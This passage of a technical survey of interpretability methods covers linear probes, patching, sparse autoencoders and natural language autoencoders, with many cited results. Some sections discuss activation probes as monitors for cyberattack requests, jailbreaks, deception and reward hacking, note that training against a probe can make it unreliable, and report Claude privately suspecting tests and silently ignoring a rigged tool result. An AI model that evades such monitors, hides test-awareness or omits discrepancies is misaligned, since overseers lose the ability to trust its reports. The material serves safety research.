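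Hänni and colleagues conclude that a probe may detect concepts that a network never uses. They suggest this could explain a 2024 finding by Samuel Marks that linear probes can read arbitrary exclusive-ors of concepts from language models. If x, y and "x and y" are all linearly readable, then the exclusive-or of x and y is too, because it equals x + y − 2(x and y). The theorem assumes sparse yes-or-no features and a sufficiently wide layer, and trained networks don't make every exclusive-or readable. For example, linear probes failed to read a tile's colour from the Othello network, though colour is an exclusive-or of the tile's ownership and whose turn it is.

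Researchers can check for this by fitting the same probe to a copy of the network with random weights, as Hewitt and Liang did with ELMo. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) did so for DINOv3, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels. They drew artificial scenes with four people and two animals and fitted ridge probes to predict the 12 position coordinates from the network's 768-dimensional output. The probes had an average R² of 0.88 on the trained network and 0.33 on the random copy. But both fits used the same fixed penalty, which constrained the probes more on the random network because its features varied less. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, the random copy reached 0.66, which closed more than half of the gap. In a simulation with only two underlying variables, probes did as well on random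 networks with about 100 hidden neurons as on trained ones.

Kutluozen and colleagues also ran the regression in reverse, to measure how much of the activations' variance the positions account for. The share was 18% in the trained network and 2% in the random copy, so training had greatly increased it. This still doesn't measure whether the network uses the positions, since a network can rely on a feature that accounts for very little variance. The researchers acknowledge that their measure undervalues such features.

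Untrained networks often score well because they preserve simple properties of the input. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.869 for probes that predict whether one of an AI agent's tool calls depends on another. The same probes scored 0.755 on a randomly initialised model, and five numbers describing only the positions of the calls scored 0.792. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), single random directions in layer 8 of Qwen3-VL-8B separated navigation tasks from Boolean ones with 82.5% accuracy on average, because the wording differed so much. The direction that had a very strong effect on the model under intervention separated them with only 54% accuracy.

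Not every property can be read from a random network. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search for 175 features in the raw coordinates of three language models. In copies with random weights, no feature met the search criterion for two of the models, and 11 did for the third. If a probe reads a property better from a trained model than from its random copy, training made the property easier to read, but that can happen as a side effect of learning something else.

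### Removing what the probe reads

One way to test whether the output depends on a feature is to remove the feature and see how much worse the model gets. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed this test for BERT. For a property such as a word's part of speech, the procedure is:

1. Fit a linear probe for the property.
2. Subtract from every activation its component along the probe direction, so that the probe gives the same score for every word.
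3. Fit a new probe to what remains, remove its direction as well, and repeat until new probes do no better than chance.
4. Pass the altered activations on to the part of the model that predicts words, and measure how much the predictions worsen.
5. Compare the loss with that from removing the same number of random directions.

Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property from BERT and how much that property mattered to BERT's predictions.

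Removing the direction a probe reads can leave some of the feature behind and can also damage other features. Both happen in the two-neuron layer that stores cat along (1, 0) and happy along (0.71, 0.71), where the cat probe is (1, −1). Subtracting the component along the cat probe moves the activation of a cat text from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The cat probe now reads 0, but the happy probe, (0, 1.41), reads 0.71 on a text that isn't happy. If each feature is present in half of the texts, independently of the other, a new probe on the remaining direction still detects cats with an AUROC of 0.75. Removing that direction too would leave nothing in the layer, so the model would get worse at anything that depends on the happy feature, even if it didn't use the cat feature.

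A better method here is to measure the feature with the probe and subtract it along the feature direction. If w is the cat probe and a is the cat direction, h − (w·h)a removes cat and leaves happy unchanged. This requires a good estimate of a.

Even after all linearly readable information about a property is removed, the property can remain in a non-linear form that later layers can use, and there may be a second copy at another token. A small effect from removal is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a feature. Removing the French neuron barely affected the largest Pythia model that Gurnee and colleagues tested, perhaps because other neurons carried the same information.

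Researchers can also remove parts of a probe direction, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) does with a probe for true and false statements in Gemma 2 9B. It breaks the direction into sparse autoencoder units and ranks them by their alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's behaviour is to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing units that ranked highly on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of units from the probe's list alone flipped 6%, and removing random units flipped 1%. So the model used part of what the probe was reading, but the probe's weights alone could not identify that part.

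### Patching activations

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another input instead of removing part of it:

1. Choose two inputs that differ in the feature, such as an English sentence and its French translation.
2. Run the model on the French sentence and record the activation at one layer and token.
3. Run the model on the English sentence, replace the activation at that layer and token with the recorded one, and let the model finish.
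4. Measure whether the output moves towards the output for the French sentence.

The network itself produces the inserted vector, so strange side effects are less likely than after a removal. However, the vector carries everything the network represents at that token, so a change in the output may have nothing to do with French. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing inputs that differ as little as possible apart from language, or by swapping only the component along one direction.

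Swapping activations along one direction can mislead by activating a dormant pathway, as in the three-neuron example from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Neuron 1 copies the input but isn't connected to the output, and neuron 2 is normally 0. If the input is 0 in the first run and 1 in the second, the two neurons hold (0, 0) in the first run and (1, 0) in the second. Replacing the first run's component along the neurons' sum with the second run's sets them to (0.5, 0.5). Neuron 2 now has a value it never takes on a real input, and the output changes. Copying both neurons in full from the second run gives (1, 0), which doesn't change the output.

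Patching the whole layer is therefore a useful check. The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-2, where patching one direction within a layer of neurons changed the model's answer but patching the entire layer did not. Others object to calling this an "illusion" because ordinary patches also change parts of an activation that the next weights ignore. They regard the effect as a finding about how the network distributes information. But if an effect disappears when we patch the whole layer, it is poor evidence that the network uses that direction on ordinary inputs.

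Rozner and Shain (2026) note in *Perturbation* that distributed alignment search, which looks for the most effective direction, can find directions with substantial effects even in randomly initialised models, where there should be no mechanism to find. Interventions that learn their direction therefore need a control on an untrained model as much as probes do.

Rozner and Shain propose a test in which they briefly train a model on a single corrupted example, such as a sentence with "tall" in place of "taller", and measure how far the change spreads to other words. The test does not involve a direction. In RoBERTa-large, the change spread mainly among words that use "-er" in the same way, either as a comparative ("taller") or to make a noun from a verb ("teacher"). The spread separated the two uses with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.52 in an untrained copy.

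### Rhyme planning in three model families

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared probing and patching on the same activations. They asked language models to complete rhyming couplets with first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright". A model could choose the rhyme at the line break, before writing the second line, or look back at "fright" when it reaches the last word.

Ma and Rui fitted linear probes to 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the model's second line, and tested them on 200 more. The word came on average eight tokens after the line break. Probes looking eight tokens ahead in ordinary text did no better than a guess from word frequencies, but probes at the line break in the couplets did much better. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, the line-break probes also clearly beat probes at the first token of the second line. In Gemma 3,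 the gap between these two probes rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one.

The patching experiment used pairs of first lines that ended in different words, such as "fright" and "fear". The researchers inserted the activations from one line while the model completed the other, and counted how often the completion rhymed with the last word of the line the activations came from. The table shows the results of patching all layers at one token, with 100 completions per figure.

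| Model | Rhyme word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

A patch at the line break had an effect only in Gemma 3 27B. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time in that model, patches at the rhyme word worked in the early layers and lost most of their effect around layer 30, where patches at the line break began to work, reaching 63% at layer 33. Adding the difference between average activations for two rhymes gave the same result in the largest model of each family. As controls, Ma and Rui inserted a vector of zeros or an activation from an unrelated sentence at the rhyme word, and neither produced many of the new rhymes.

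Ma and Rui suggest that attention may copy information about the rhyme from the rhyme word to the line break without any later component using it. This would explain why the probes succeeded on Qwen3 and Llama 3. Someone using only probes would have concluded that all three families plan at the line break.

The models may still use the copy at the line break despite the near-zero results, because the original rhyme word stayed in place during those patches. If a model reads both tokens but relies mainly on the word, its output would still follow the word. The experiment shows that the copy at the line break cannot override the word in these models. The 63% figure also comes from only five pairs of lines, and results for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%.

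### Features that matter but are hard to read

Patching an activation can also change the output even when a probe reads little from that activation. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer they had trained to count black shapes on a grid. The network has one token for each image patch and an extra CLS token, from which it produces its answer.

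Researchers took the middle-layer activation of a square from an image with two shapes and patched it into the same square in an image with only that shape. The model's answer changed from 1 to 2, although the patched token still depicted a single square. Probes could only weakly decode the total count from such tokens in these layers. In the last layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate on these tokens, but patching them had no effect. Probes on the CLS token reached about 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the last layers.

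The probes may do poorly in the middle layers partly because they had too little training data. They were trained on 750 of the dataset's 1,000 images, and the activations have 768 dimensions. The tokens may also hold something other than the total, such as a rough sign that there are other shapes elsewhere. That would explain why, in images with three or four shapes, patching often moved the answer in the right direction but did not restore the full count.

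Researchers sometimes fail to read a feature that affects the output because of the decoder they use. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) covers 72 combinations of model and task. In ten of them, steering worked but neither the logit lens (which applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate activation) nor a tuned version of it could read the answer. A small non-linear probe recovered the answer in five of the ten, and no decoder the researchers tried worked in the other five.

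### Readable features that the output does not express

A feature can be easy to read from a model's activations long before the output reflects it. *Learning to Read Out* gives an example from early in the training of Pythia-1B. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model ranked "is" above the correct "are". Applying the output layer from the end of training to the same activation reversed the ranking. The activation already encoded that the subject was plural, but the output layer had not yet learned to use it. In small models trained from scratch, raising only the output layer's learning rate closed such gaps between encoding and output sooner.

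Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, looked for a similar delay in six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points during training. Probes for the correct answer in four kinds of simple task had an AUROC of at least 0.990 from the first checkpoint, step 1,000. The models' own preference for the correct answer developed much later. In the largest model, the AUROC of this preference rose from 0.524 to 0.909 and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint.

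Xun then steered the models by adding the probe direction to the activation, and compared the effect with that of adding random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the probe direction did no better or worse than random ones. In four, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the answer the wrong way, and in one it helped. Chance alone would produce about two such exceptions. Xun concludes that as training continues, the models encode the answer more strongly in their activations but the output layer uses it less.

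The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that the probe direction is a poor way to control these models. Xun tested no other direction, and a probe's fitted weights can point in a direction that barely affects the network, as Emneby and colleagues showed for unpenalised regression probes. The largest effect in the grid was 0.016, below the measurement noise in the two largest models (0.029 and 0.033). The grid started at step 1,000, so it cannot show how much of the early readability was already present in the untrained network.

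*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) found a lasting gap between probe and model accuracy in fully trained models. It used yes-or-no questions about cause and effect whose prompts contradict common sense, for example by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. In each of eight models, a probe fitted only on questions that agree with common sense recovered the answer the prompt supports for at least 96.9% of 80 questions that contradict it. The models' own answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time, and larger Qwen models did no better than small ones.

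Their interventions on Qwen2.5 7B had mixed results. They estimated a direction from the differences between the activations for a question and its reverse ("does A cause B?" and "does B cause A?"). Removing it at layer 27 cut the difference between the model's output probabilities for the two questions by 96%, while removing a random direction had no effect. This is weaker evidence of use than it sounds, because the direction was by construction the main difference between such pairs, and removing it near the end of a 28-layer model was bound to make their outputs more alike. LEACE, a method for erasing all linearly readable information about a label, cut the difference by only 22%.

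Swapping the value along the direction changed the model's accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. Replacing the whole activation at layer 27 with one from a matching common-sense question corrected 57% of 42 answers, well above the controls. But all 42 answers were wrong to begin with and there were only two options, so inserting answers unrelated to the question would also correct about half. These tests leave open whether the model computes the supported answer and then overrides it, or whether the probe combines information that the model never puts together.

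### From a used feature to a mechanism

Even a convincing patch reaches only level 5. It shows that a later part of the network responds to an activation at one place, but not which components wrote the feature there, which components read it, or what they compute with it.

The residual stream helps to find the components that wrote it. Because it is a sum of the components' outputs, a probe's score on it splits exactly into one contribution from each component:

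s = w·(token vector) + w·(output of component 1) + w·(output of component 2) + … + b

For a French probe with a score of 3.1, we might find that the token's own vector contributed 0.2, one attention head in layer 6 contributed 2.4, and everything else contributed 0.5. That head is a natural place to look first. The breakdown does not show where the head got its information, and it is affected by any flaw in the probe direction, such as a large weight that only cancels another feature.

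Fitting probes at successive layers narrows the search, because a sudden rise in accuracy suggests that something between two layers made the feature readable. *Inside the Loop* (2026) applies this to transformers that run the same few layers repeatedly and are trained to follow a permutation for up to 15 steps, moving from one item to the next at each step. It fits a probe for every intermediate item at every depth and records the first depth at which the probe's held-out accuracy is at least 50 percentage points above that of a probe fitted to shuffled labels, with an untrained model as a control. If an item first becomes readable at layer 8, the components of that layer are the first candidates for having produced it.

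The timetable can mislead because accuracy may rise when the information changes to a format that suits a linear probe, as Acharya and colleagues warned about their spelling results. The item may also have been present earlier at a token that nobody probed. Patching across the same layers and tokens helps distinguish these cases.

Huang and Chang combined the two kinds of profile into an account of their counting network, which they call preliminary because they did not trace individual attention heads. In the early layers, the answer depends on whether there is a shape at each position. In the middle layers, attention may be moving information about the count from the shapes' tokens into the CLS token, which would explain why patching the CLS token there has no lasting effect. By the last layers, the CLS token has settled and the network no longer uses the other tokens, although a probe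 can now read the count from them.

Ma and Rui traced which attention heads carry the rhyme from the rhyme word to the line break. Their patches had located the change in Gemma 3 27B around layer 30, so they examined layers 27 to 45 and ranked the heads by how strongly the line break attended to the rhyme word. They ran the prompt ending in "fright" with only the activation at the rhyme word replaced by the one for "fear", and recorded what each head wrote at the line break. They then ran the original prompt again, inserting only the recorded outputs of selected heads at the line break. Inserting the outputs of five heads in layers 28 and 30 made 57% of the completions rhyme with "fear", which is 90% of the effect of replacing the entire activation at the best layer. Randomly chosen heads had no effect, and neither did the blocks of neurons. Patching one head at a time had not worked either,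 so testing heads only individually would have missed all five.

This identifies which components carry the rhyme to the line break. It does not explain how later layers find a word that fits both the rhyme and the sentence, or which heads read the rhyme when the model reaches the end of the line. Ma and Rui also leave open whether Gemma reads the line break in normal generation or responds to it only when someone inserts a different rhyme. They could test this by disabling the five heads, leaving the rhyme word in place, and checking whether the model still rhymes.

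## When to use a probe and when to use a mechanistic method

The choice of method depends on the question. Probes are good at detecting a property that a researcher can name and label, such as whether a text is in French, and a researcher who only needs to do that can skip circuit analysis. Sparse autoencoders, and newer methods that describe activations in words, can reveal properties that nobody has thought to name. Circuit analysis explains how an output arises and predicts what a change to the network would do, but it can take much more work. For example, finding the five attention heads that carry rhyme information through Gemma 3 27B is much harder than fitting a probe.

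### Labels and rare examples

A probe needs labelled examples, but a language model can write them cheaply. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used 144 short texts per concept, some containing the concept and some not. Each text cost less than $0.00006, so the training data for one probe cost less than a cent.

Real positive examples can be scarce. A developer may have thousands of records of a model behaving well and only three of it misbehaving. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, simulated this situation by training probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers to questions the model could answer correctly. They used 1 to 10 positive examples and either an equal number of negatives or many more (1,750 emails or 340 answers). For the five best kinds of probe, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by an average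 of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains shrank to 0.000 and 0.007.

Extra negatives help only up to a limit, as the difference of class means illustrates. If both classes vary equally, the variance of the sampling error in this difference is proportional to 1/(number of positives) + 1/(number of negatives). Five positives and five negatives give 0.4, while five positives and 1,750 negatives give 0.2006, about the same as ten of each. Adding negatives to a balanced training set therefore helps at most as much as doubling the set. When there are already plenty of positives, the error is small and halving its variance changes little.

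Tyagi and Heimersheim asked a language model to write new positive examples based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised the AUROC by 0.026, roughly as much as doubling the number of real examples would have. Multiplying it by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because they began to detect the style of the generated texts. Probes on larger Qwen models tended to need fewer positives, though not in every comparison.

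The word "reliable" in the paper's title somewhat overstates the results. Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, and the extra negatives did not clearly help on a new kind of data, spam text messages. They raised the AUROC there by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false alarm rate by 3.1 percentage points. A handful of positives would not be enough for a property with a weaker signal, such as the one in the earlier calculation where 100 examples gave an AUROC of 0.59.

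### Monitoring every request

A fitted probe needs very little computation to run, because the network has already computed the activations. A linear probe on 4,096 neurons adds 4,096 multiplications per token, whereas a second language model checking the same text applies billions of weights.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has used their findings to deploy probes in Gemini. They trained most of the probes on short requests and tested them on many other kinds, including requests hidden among code in prompts of up to about a million tokens. The table compares several probes with a prompt that asks Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the request.

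| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary requests | Known jailbreaks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 3.0% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe over windows of 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 2.64% |
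| Attention probe trained on long requests | 1.3% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 2.04% |

(A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. The weighted error covers nine test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as a missed attack.)

The plain linear probe failed on long requests because it averages its score over all tokens. If 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt ask for an attack, they make up only 1/9,000 of the average. Taking the highest score instead finds those tokens, but a few of the hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens will also score high, which causes more false alarms. Averaging within windows of 10 tokens and taking the highest average is a compromise. Training on long requests worked as well, but raised the training cost 22-fold.

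Only the first two rows are linear probes. An attention probe passes each activation through a small non-linear network and learns how much weight to give each token. It can still work with polysemantic neurons because its first step takes weighted sums of them, but the proof that a linear probe's best score does not depend on the neuron axes explains only part of why it works.

Flash had a lower error than the probes, but it cost more than 10,000 times as much to run. Kramár and colleagues therefore let the probe decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to Flash. The probe's cost is negligible, so the combination's cost, as a fraction of Flash's, is close to the share of requests passed on. One combination cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash, which means it passed on about 2% of requests, and it had a lower error than Flash alone. Passing on 8% also gave a lower error than either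 classifier alone. The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings.

This arrangement also handles the false alarms that arise when a property is rare. At the 1.2% rate in the table, a million long ordinary requests would give about 12,000 false alarms. That is far too many requests to refuse, but checking them with a language model takes far less compute than checking all million. Attacks were harder to catch when a language model had disguised them by rewriting the requests as stories. The probe with 10-token windows missed 42% of these and Flash missed 21%.

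Reading activations adds little when the output already shows what the researcher is looking for. *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* gives the example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its trainers did not intend. In its experiment, reinforcement learning mostly produced crude hacks that a check of the output could find, and almost never the subtler ones for which a probe would be most useful. An activation monitor can still give an earlier warning. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) proposes one that looks for signs of reward hacking while the model is still writing. Training a model to lower a probe's score can make the probe unreliable instead of removing the behaviour, as *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* discusses.

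### How a sparse autoencoder undoes polysemanticity

For an activation vector h, unit i of a sparse autoencoder computes a weighted sum of the neurons, eᵢ·h + cᵢ, and outputs this value zᵢ if it exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activation as

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + a constant vector

where each dᵢ is a learned direction. Training minimises the squared length of h − ĥ plus a penalty, λ, for each active unit.

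An autoencoder's encoder vector eᵢ works like a probe direction, and its decoder vector dᵢ works like a feature direction. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, therefore treat an autoencoder as a set of linear probes whose labels are not yet known. They steer with dᵢ rather than eᵢ because, as Haufe and colleagues showed, the weights used to extract a signal need not resemble the signal.

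The plane with three feature directions at 120° shows how this can work. Its two neurons are polysemantic. Suppose the autoencoder has three units, with eᵢ and dᵢ both equal to the i-th feature direction and all thresholds and constants at zero:

| Active features | Neurons | Units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) | (0, 0, 1) |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

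When one feature is active, only one unit responds and the autoencoder rebuilds the activation perfectly. When two are active, the right units respond at half strength, and the rebuilt activation is half the correct length. The method therefore depends on features being rare, as the detectors did in the earlier examples of interference.

Someone still has to work out what each unit means, usually by asking a language model to describe the texts that activate it most. These descriptions can be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports a unit that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 but was automatically described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

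### Absorption

The penalty on active units can also make a unit that appears to track a named feature stay off on some inputs that have the feature. Suppose a network stores "starts with S" and "is the word 'short'" along directions a_S and a_short, which have length 1 and are at right angles. The activation for the word "short" is a_S + a_short. An autoencoder with one unit for each feature would need both units to reconstruct it.

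The autoencoder can also represent "short" with one fewer active unit. The "short" unit writes a_S + a_short by itself, and the "starts with S" unit reads along a_S − a_short, which gives 1 for every other word beginning with S and 0 for "short". The autoencoder still rebuilds every activation as accurately as before, so the penalty favours this solution. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect absorption: a specific unit takes over part of a general feature, and the general unit stays inactive on those inputs.

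"A is for Absorption" first produced feature absorption in an artificial layer with four features at right angles, one present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, a four-unit autoencoder recovered all of them. When one rare feature occurred only together with the common one, the unit for the common feature stopped responding on inputs that contained both. This lowers the average number of active units per input from 0.40 to 0.35. Superposition was not the cause, because the layer had 50 dimensions for only four features.

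Chanin and colleagues then found absorption in autoencoders trained on real language models. In an autoencoder for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, unit 6510 responded to words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but not to "short". Unit 1085 responded to "short" instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as aligned with a probe for "starts with S" as unit 6510's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the feature.

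Interventions on prompts that asked for a word's first letter confirmed this. On "short", setting unit 1085 to zero changed the model's preference for the correct letter far more than setting any other unit to zero. After the part of the unit's direction that lay along the probe was removed, setting the unit to zero had little effect.

Every autoencoder tested had the same problem, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the number of units or the strength of the penalty didn't solve it. No autoencoder unit matched the ordinary probes at recognising first letters. Autoencoders with few active units tended to have precise units that missed many words, while those with many active units tended to have units that missed fewer words but were less precise.

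*SAEBench (2025)*, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, gives the example of a unit that might respond to 95% of words beginning with S and miss an arbitrary 5%. If the unit never responds to other words, its AUROC is still 0.975, so a high score can hide the gap. In a monitor for deception, the missing cases could be one particular kind of lie. A probe's training objective, unlike a sparse autoencoder's, does not reward leaving out cases that another unit covers.

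### Probes against autoencoders on 113 datasets

Even with gaps, autoencoder units might help a probe. If one or two units correspond to the property, fitting weights on those should take fewer examples than fitting thousands of weights on raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline was on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The researchers used Gemma 2 9B for the main experiments and repeated the central ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

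The probe for each task was a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, fitted on the 16 or 128 units whose average activity differed most between the classes. The alternatives, trained on raw activations, were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

Comparing the best autoencoder with one of these would have been unfair, because among many autoencoders, one will do well on the test data by luck. The researchers instead imagined a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one with the best validation score and only then looks at its test score. They measured whether adding autoencoder probes to the options improved that test score. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner would have chosen an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding these probes slightly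 lowered the average test score.

They then made the tasks harder in four ways:

- Few examples: between 2 and 1,024 for training.
- Unbalanced classes: between 5% and 95% positive.
- Wrong labels: up to half of the training labels flipped.
- Changed test data: eight datasets in which the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language.

Autoencoder probes gave no meaningful average improvement when examples were few or classes were unbalanced, although a practitioner choosing by validation score picked them on up to 40 tasks. Validation scores are misleading when labels are wrong or the test data differs from the training data, so the researchers compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression in those settings. The autoencoder probe did no better with wrong labels and often did worse when the test data differed.

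A single unit used to recognise the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The unit's description mentioned living rooms but not that the unit depended on the language.

An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on one dataset. It used each unit's highest value over all the tokens of a text, while the 113-task comparison used only the last token. When the researchers repeated the comparison with highest values on 60 of the datasets, autoencoder probes beat the last-token alternatives on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. The share dropped to 8.7% after they added to the alternatives a probe that learns how to weight each token's raw activations. Much of the apparent advantage came from comparing a method that reads the whole text with one that reads only the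 last token.

Despite these results, networks may still store features much as autoencoders assume, since even the true features might help a probe only a little, as the researchers acknowledge. In tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, searching separately for the best sparse code for each input did slightly better than a probe but took more computation. For a named property, though, the evidence gives little reason to put a trained autoencoder between the activations and the probe.

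### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

Wu and colleagues compared methods on a much larger set of concepts and tested steering as well as detection. For each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, they took 500 concepts from the published descriptions of autoencoder units. The detection tests included difficult negatives, such as texts that use an ambiguous word in a different sense.

For steering, a language model gave each steered response three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0.

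| Method | Detection AUROC | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| One direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder unit chosen using the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts, without activations | 0.914 | not tested |
| Autoencoder unit chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
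| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |

The autoencoder scored poorly at detection mostly because the descriptions were wrong or shallow. Choosing a unit by how well it separated the labelled examples raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, but someone with those labels could also fit a probe and get 0.940. The word-count score suggests that many of the concepts were recognisable from vocabulary alone, so small differences at the top of the table are weak evidence of which method reads a model's activations best.

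The linear probe was one of the best detectors but one of the worst ways to steer, as expected given the difference between reading and writing directions. Autoencoder units also steered poorly, however they were chosen. Telling the model to include the concept worked best, and Wu and colleagues conclude that steering through activations is far less effective than prompting.

Jørgensen and Hansen replied that the benchmark had used poorly labelled units. They collected posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They matched units to tags by checking whether a unit responded to a large enough share of a post's tokens, and kept the 50 best matches in each forum. With these units, steering Gemma 2 9B did about as well as LoRA had on that model in the earlier comparison (about 0.6, against 1.07 for prompting). Prompting also scored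 higher on the new topics than it had before, and it still did better than steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen show that some units steer well, but not that an autoencoder can steer towards any concept a user names. They kept only topics that had at least 50 posts and already had a closely matching unit, while Wu and colleagues had to find a direction for every concept on their list. The matching also needed labelled data and, for most forums, up to a day on a GPU node. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and mainly value it for checking what a unit represents, since a description that also predicts the effect of steering is less likely to reflect a quirk of the dataset.

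### Finding properties nobody has named

A probe only tests for a concept that someone has chosen in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder can reveal patterns nobody thought to look for. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes two faulty datasets found this way. One was meant for distinguishing human text from ChatGPT text. A unit that responded mostly to full stops separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, which led the researchers to notice that the ChatGPT texts usually ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The other was a well-known set of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, in which another unit kept responding to ungrammatical sentences that were labelled grammatical. Three language models voting on 1,000 of the sentences disagreed with 25% of the labels.

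Logistic regression could have exposed both problems. When run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, the fitted probe, too, responded most to punctuation. The autoencoder's practical advantage was that somebody had already computed and published descriptions of its units.

An autoencoder can list only the features its units capture, and good scores don't guarantee that these are the network's own features. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

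A newer method describes activations in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained two copies of a language model together. The first receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, and the final reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance of the activations. To keep the descriptions readable, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of text.

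Researchers used the method to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model answered, as if it had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. It is hard to see which probe anyone would have trained to find this.

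In another test, automated investigators had to discover why a model had learned odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The model had learned from invented documents that the systems grading it preferred such things. Investigators with language descriptions could find this cause without seeing the model's training data. Sparse autoencoder units revealed some of the habits but not the cause, and did not reliably improve the investigators' success rate.

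The descriptions also contain many false statements. For example, the description of a passage about Korean historical records might name a source the passage never mentions. Claims about the general theme were more accurate than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to suggest hypotheses, then check those hypotheses by other means.

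Describing every token would also take a lot of compute, since a description can run to nearly 500 tokens. For a 1,000-token text, the model could have to write almost half a million. When the researchers looked for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested, they sampled 50 tokens from each transcript. On most evaluations they found suspicion that Claude had not expressed. On one, which tests whether the model will resort to blackmail, they found less suspicion than Claude had openly written, because the 50 tokens, out of several thousand, mostly missed the relevant passage. A probe could score every token once the descriptions had suggested what to look for.

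### Explaining an output

Neither a detector nor a description shows how the network arrives at its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and required it to use a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy.

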